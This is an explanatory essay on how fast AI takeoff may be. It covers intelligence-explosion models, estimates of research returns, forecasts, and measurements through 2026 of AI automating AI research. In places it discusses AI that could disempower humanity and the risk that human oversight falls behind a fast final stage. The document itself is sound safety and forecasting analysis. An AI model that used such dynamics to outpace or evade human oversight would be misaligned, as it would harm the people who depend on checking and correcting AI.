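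The history of automation suggests that AI could do the tasks that suit it long before it can do everything. Davidson notes that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1700, using methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest.

The model assumes that AI improves continuously, so it can't be evidence that AI will. But it does show that a slightly different assumption can change whether a takeoff counts as "slow". In its median results, the world economy is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years two years before full automation and 0.7 years one year before. If growth rises smoothly between these points, output grows about 1.8-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, just short of the twofold growth that Christiano's test requires for a slow takeoff.

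The economic figures are probably too high, because the model assumes that people use each AI as soon as it exists. Davidson expects aligned AI to take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, even if its abilities grow by that much in three. The economy could therefore still look fairly familiar when AI can do all cognitive work. But he thinks there is only about a 15% chance that AI will add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity. If he is right, people will very probably see large effects beforehand, though they may not have long to respond.

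### Could software alone set off an explosion?

Davidson expected superintelligence within a year after those three, largely because so much AI labour would be available for AI research.

In an *intelligence explosion*, AI makes years of AI progress in months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on software because developers can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. It describes the evidence that software alone could cause an explosion as preliminary, but recommends that governments urgently prepare for one.

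Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the mechanism with a toy model. Suppose one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to make AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

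Now suppose that each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers and takes 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point the model predicts infinite progress. Real progress would meet physical limits first, but nobody knows how far above human ability those limits are.

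The general version uses a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. For software to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled, so each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. This is more than 1 if *r* is below 1, and less than 1 if *r* is above 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days and *r* stays the same.

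| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8-fold improvement in 210 days; the next doubling takes 240 more |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 32-fold improvement in about 300 days |
| 1 | The same | About 4,000-fold improvement in 360 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | Reaches physical limits within about 275 days |
| 2 | 0.71 times | Reaches physical limits within about 102 days |

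Even in the cases where progress slows, it is fast at first. Eth and Davidson think a 30-fold improvement in a year may be roughly the current pace, counting better hardware and higher spending, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

### What the estimates of *r* are worth

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the effort put into it grows. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson use a typical improvement of 28% a year and growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of about 4, though they warn against relying on this figure.

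Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced more careful methods. Eth and Davidson report its central estimates as 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Counting researchers is a crude way to measure effort, and none of these fields is very similar to building a general AI researcher.

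Eth and Davidson raise the estimates because the estimates leave out some improvements, such as better ways of using a finished model and new abilities. Their best guess for present conditions is an *r* of between 1 and 4. But researchers have had more computing power every year, and some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from bigger experiments. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. In the table, the low end of that range gives an eightfold improvement in seven months, and the high end gives an explosion that is over in less than four months.

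*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI has to improve itself faster than new ideas become harder to find, and extra research labour has to substitute for missing computing power. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose labour and computing power matter equally at the start, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while computing power stays fixed. In a standard economic model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two, research output only doubles, because there aren't enough computers to test the ideas. With an elasticity of 2, it grows about 266-fold. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect a value around 0.5.

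Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could get round part of the shortage of compute by running smaller experiments, planning them better and stopping them as soon as the result was clear. Training time is another obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. But if algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. They therefore expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

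They call a software explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, which seems about as much as the evidence supports. The estimates of *r* fall on both sides of the critical value of 1, and the adjustments that determine which side is right are mostly judgement. Smooth progress so far is not a reason to dismiss the possibility, since an *r* above 1 also produces a smooth curve.

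AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts more weight on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In this model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste, and then improves itself. Once AI does all the coding, the shortage of computing power for experiments makes further improvements in coding less and less useful. Whether there is an intelligence explosion then depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas run out. In some simulations, superintelligence comes within months of AI matching the best researchers. In others, progress fizzles out until more computing power is available. Kokotajlo, who worked on the model, trusts it less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will happen.

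### The probabilities people have given

| Forecaster and date | What the forecast covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, reported by Astral Codex Ten in 2022 | A fast takeoff | About 1/3 |
| Davidson, 2023 | From AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100% | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3, 80% under 10 |
| Davidson, 2023 | From AI that can do 20% of AI research and development to AI that can do 100% | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3, 70% under 10 |
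| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, December 2025 | From AI that can do all of a leading project's coding to superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 |

Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because Davidson's forecasts stop at AI that matches human professionals, while Lifland's continue to AI far beyond them. Davidson's two rows differ because he expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so the period measured for research starts earlier. Lifland's figures also include his judgement about what the model leaves out. The model alone gave 26% for less than a year and 43% for less than three years, and he raised the second figure mainly because AI might also automate chip production and the wider economy.

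Davidson's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff may now be too low. AI Futures Project points out that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than his model assumed, and that with newer data his model predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. If effective compute grew by two orders of magnitude a year during takeoff instead of 1.3, his middle estimate of takeoff length would fall from 2.7 years to less than two. He also found that if human-level AI needed much less training than he had assumed, the chance of a takeoff in under a year would rise from 25% to 40%.

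There may also be no takeoff. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect automated science to speed up research only modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down. In that case, safety work aimed at either a gradual or a sudden takeoff wouldn't matter much, and the comparison between the two wouldn't change.

A continuous takeoff is highly likely, since a jump would require one of Yudkowsky's mechanisms to operate in a field where companies are spending heavily to find every improvement. It also seems likely, though less so, that AI will have visible effects before the decisive system is built. On the forecasts above, the chance that several years will pass between automated research and superintelligence is at most 50%. So the 70% in the worked example is a reasonable probability that the world will change visibly first, but it is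 too high for a takeoff in which people also have years to react at the end.

### If the last stage takes only months

Suppose AI improves continuously for years, automates AI research, and becomes superintelligent a few months later. The three supposed advantages of a gradual takeoff would then hold to different degrees.

Researchers keep what they learned from weaker systems before the last stage, but they learn little during it. With an *r* of 2 in the table, the first 51 days bring only a fourfold improvement, and the rest comes in the next 51. A developer that needs six months to fix a failure would still be working on one from before the explosion. Researchers' earlier lessons would have to apply to systems far stronger than any they had had time to study.

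The biggest loss in a faster takeoff is the chance to make decisions along the way. Davidson notes in his slides that there would be fewer warnings of AI's abilities and dangers, so fewer governments would get involved and they would find it harder to agree. A legislature couldn't pass a law during those 102 days, so almost everything would depend on one earlier decision about whether to let AI take over AI research, and on what conditions.

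Of the advantages of a gradual takeoff, help from AI is reduced least when the last stage is short, because the same AI labour that shortens the stage can also do safety research. That help is still limited. If a fifth of safety research can't be sped up, as in the earlier example, a four-month stage yields at most 20 months of progress. Developers would also need to prepare tests, monitoring and a plan for dividing the labour before the stage began, since they would have no time to do so later.

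People may be able to lengthen the last stage. Eth and Davidson propose that companies measure their software progress, share the results with trusted outsiders, and agree not to let AI speed up progress beyond some limit, such as five times the recent pace, without specific precautions. A year at that limit would still bring five years of progress, but would leave time to study some of the systems along the way.

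## What measured AI progress shows about gradual takeoff

People who forecast a gradual takeoff expect AI to improve without jumps, leave people years to respond, and change the economy before it becomes overwhelming. By December 2026, several years of measurements could be compared with each expectation.

### A smooth index and uneven skills

The best evidence for continuity is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of tests into one score. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Extending the line fitted to models released up to June 2026 gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that day, scored 167.

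Progress was much slower before September 2024, at about 6 points a year. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, beat the previous record by 6.6 points, more than a year's progress at the old pace, and o1 added another 6 by December. In a separate analysis with older data, Epoch AI dated the change to around April 2024 and found that the pace rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. Either way, progress roughly doubled in speed within a few months, which shows that the trend can change quickly. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so this may have been a change of pace more than a jump.

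An index can also stay smooth while individual skills jump. If it averaged 40 tests, a model that went from 10% to 90% on one of them would raise the average by only two points.

This happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, although it ranked slightly below the previous record on Epoch's index. Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing a model's memory. So a developer can sometimes make a model perform much better at a task by changing only the software around it.

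Scores can exaggerate how abruptly the underlying ability changed. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 77% to 94% and then to 98%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.5% to 29% and then to 67%. But dangerous tasks can work the same way, so a cyberattack that needs 20 steps to go right might be almost impossible for one model and fairly easy for the next. Astra was on trend on Epoch's index, yet it was also the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical for hacking.

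The index therefore supports the assumption by Shah and his colleagues that AI's general ability improves continuously. It is much weaker evidence that there will be a warning before AI acquires a particular dangerous skill.

### How fast AI has moved in calendar time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a human expert takes to complete a task. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. To find this length, METR times people on over a hundred software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and estimates how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

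| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were around four months. METR also corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20%.

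A working month is about 160 hours, ten times as long as the last figure in the table, so reaching it takes 3.3 more doublings. That would take about 10 months at the fastest of these rates, 13 months at four months per doubling, and nearly two years at the original rate. Companies could therefore go from AI that does two-day tasks to AI that does month-long ones before legislators finish a typical debate about the first model. However, an AI that succeeds at these tasks half the time is still far from able to replace a researcher, and METR's tasks cover only software.

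The fastest rate may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress has been unusually fast because developers have been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. It predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a large share of computing power and can no longer grow faster than the rest.

METR may not be able to tell, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, a few unusual ones determine the result. Longer tasks are also expensive to prepare. Having one expert complete each of 100 month-long tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and AI would probably have advanced further before METR finished.

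Other tests have the same problem. Stanford's AI institute found that models were taking only months to master tests whose designers had expected them to stay difficult for years (Stanford HAI, 2026). This makes the final stage harder to measure just when governments most need to know how fast takeoff is moving.

### Whether the economy is changing first

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires output to double over four years, growing by an average of about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. There is little sign of such growth so far. That doesn't rule out a slow takeoff, since output hasn't doubled in a single year either. But if output were to double during 2030, takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled over the previous four years, so growth would have to speed up almost immediately.

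AI companies' revenue is growing very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Together, the two companies' revenue is only about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would take nearly three years to reach $3 trillion, the amount that Davidson thinks AI will probably add to the economy each year before it can disempower humanity. AI's value to users might reach $3 trillion a year sooner, because many people would pay more for AI than they do now.

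Most businesses have changed much less. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures reported by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. McKinsey found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

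*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may be poor forecasters of such a quickly improving technology. Still, on present evidence, AI could automate much of AI research while most of the economy looks normal, as in Cotra's scenario of a classic fast takeoff.

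### How much AI research AI already does

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's attempt to measure this directly with its R&D Automation Index. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without a person. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

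The rise from 1% to 26% looks like the steep early part of an S-shaped curve. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work rose by the same factor over the next six months, the share would reach about 92% by February 2027. Two measurements can't establish a curve, but smooth automation could plausibly go from almost none of the work to nearly all of it within a year.

There are good reasons not to read the index as a measure of speed. Anthropic had its own models rate the work using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Even if the work Claude led took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if people did the other 74% at their old pace.

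Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and The Decoder reports that human review of the code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The models' research judgement has also improved, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes for a gradual final stage. When Anthropic compared decisions in AI research, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In the AI Futures Project's model, that kind of judgement largely determines whether there is an intelligence explosion.

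### Whether research has sped up

Epoch's index does not show the overall pace of AI progress doubling between late 2024 and September 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

The trend for Anthropic alone is less clear. On Epoch's scores, the pace of improvement in its best released model slightly more than doubled, from about 11 points a year between February and November 2025 to about 23 points a year from then until the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Among its Opus models alone, the pace rose by less than a third, from about 14 points a year between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 to 17 or 18 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Release dates also distort the comparison, since Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release for months.

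METR found that AI help made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast as they would have without it. But the models could still be improving no faster than before, because progress might otherwise have slowed as good ideas became harder to find.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

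METR had earlier criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* added that the company's argument did not account for how far research could speed up before AI fully automated it. Decision points tied to full automation could therefore come too late in a takeoff.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

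AI can speed up research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI keeps getting better faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their model, this requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

- how strongly algorithms respond to more research effort, which they put at 1
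- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, which is nearly unknown
- how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's index

The first of these is essentially the *r* that Eth and Davidson estimated. With these values, the second number has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch's index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive. At the current pace, one point takes about 26 days.

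Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is worth about 7 points, while research effort also triples as companies add staff and computers. At the threshold, the 7-point gain alone would roughly triple effective research effort, so progress could continue at the same pace even if companies stopped adding staff and computers.

They estimate that each point actually makes researchers about 9% more productive. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make researchers about nine times as productive. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the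 part of research that people do.

This estimate is useful, but it is close to the threshold. The 9% is an average over more than a year in which Claude became far more useful, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, on which algorithms and training methods improve tenfold a year. Using it in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would mean the feedback is already self-sustaining. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the threshold is higher. I would put more weight on their view that the feedback is getting stronger than on whether it has passed the threshold yet.

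Even a self-sustaining acceleration might soon stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training still needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so overall efficiency hasn't quite doubled. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI can improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

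For the same reason, AI might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics without improving nearly as much at running a business. Such narrow acceleration would give people in the wider economy little warning. If a narrow system then discovered a much better way for AI to learn, AI's other abilities could catch up suddenly.

### What would point to a gradual or abrupt end

A smooth record of progress can't rule out an abrupt final stage, because feedback is hard to see while it is weak. Epoch's 90% range for the leading model at the end of 2026 reaches more than 6 points above its central forecast. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the leading model's score would take five or six months to rise above that range, but in the earlier example with an *r* of 2, the whole explosion takes less than four months. Companies would see the acceleration sooner in their unreleased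 models, but people who relied on public scores might not.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop on automated AI research, similarly warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Still, some observations would be more likely before one kind of final stage than before the other.

| What to watch | Favours a gradual final stage | Favours an abrupt one |
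|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per index point | Stays well below 15% | Rises above 15% and stays there |
| AI progress when computing power stops growing | Slows sharply | Continues at much the same pace |
| Research that is hard to check | AI keeps needing human judgement | AI soon matches its skill at programming |
| The wider economy | Grows much faster while people still do much of the AI research | Looks normal when AI does nearly all of it |

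The second row would be especially informative, because some algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale. AI might therefore invent better algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. A company could test this by giving some research teams more AI labour but no more computing power for experiments, and giving other teams more of both.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking more than test scores, which may not reflect how companies use AI. One proposed measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than people. Two others are whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. These two may matter more to safety researchers than the exact speed of AI progress, since a fast final stage is most dangerous if people's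 ability to check AI falls behind.
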